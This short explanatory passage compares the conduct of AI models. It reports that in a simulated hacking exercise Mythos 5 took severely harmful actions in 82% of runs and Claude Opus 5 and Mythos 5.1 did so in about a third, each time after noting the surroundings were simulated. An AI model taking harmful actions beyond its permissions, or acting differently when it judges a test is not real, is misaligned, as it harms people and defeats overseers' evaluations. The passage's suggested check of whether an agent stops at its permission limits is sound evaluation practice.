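Conduct can also improve in newer models. In the simulated hacking exercise where Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. They did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. A programmer who watches a new agent finish a job faster learns about its ability. She can also learn a little about its conduct by giving it a harmless task that it can't complete within its permissions and seeing whether it stops and tells her so.
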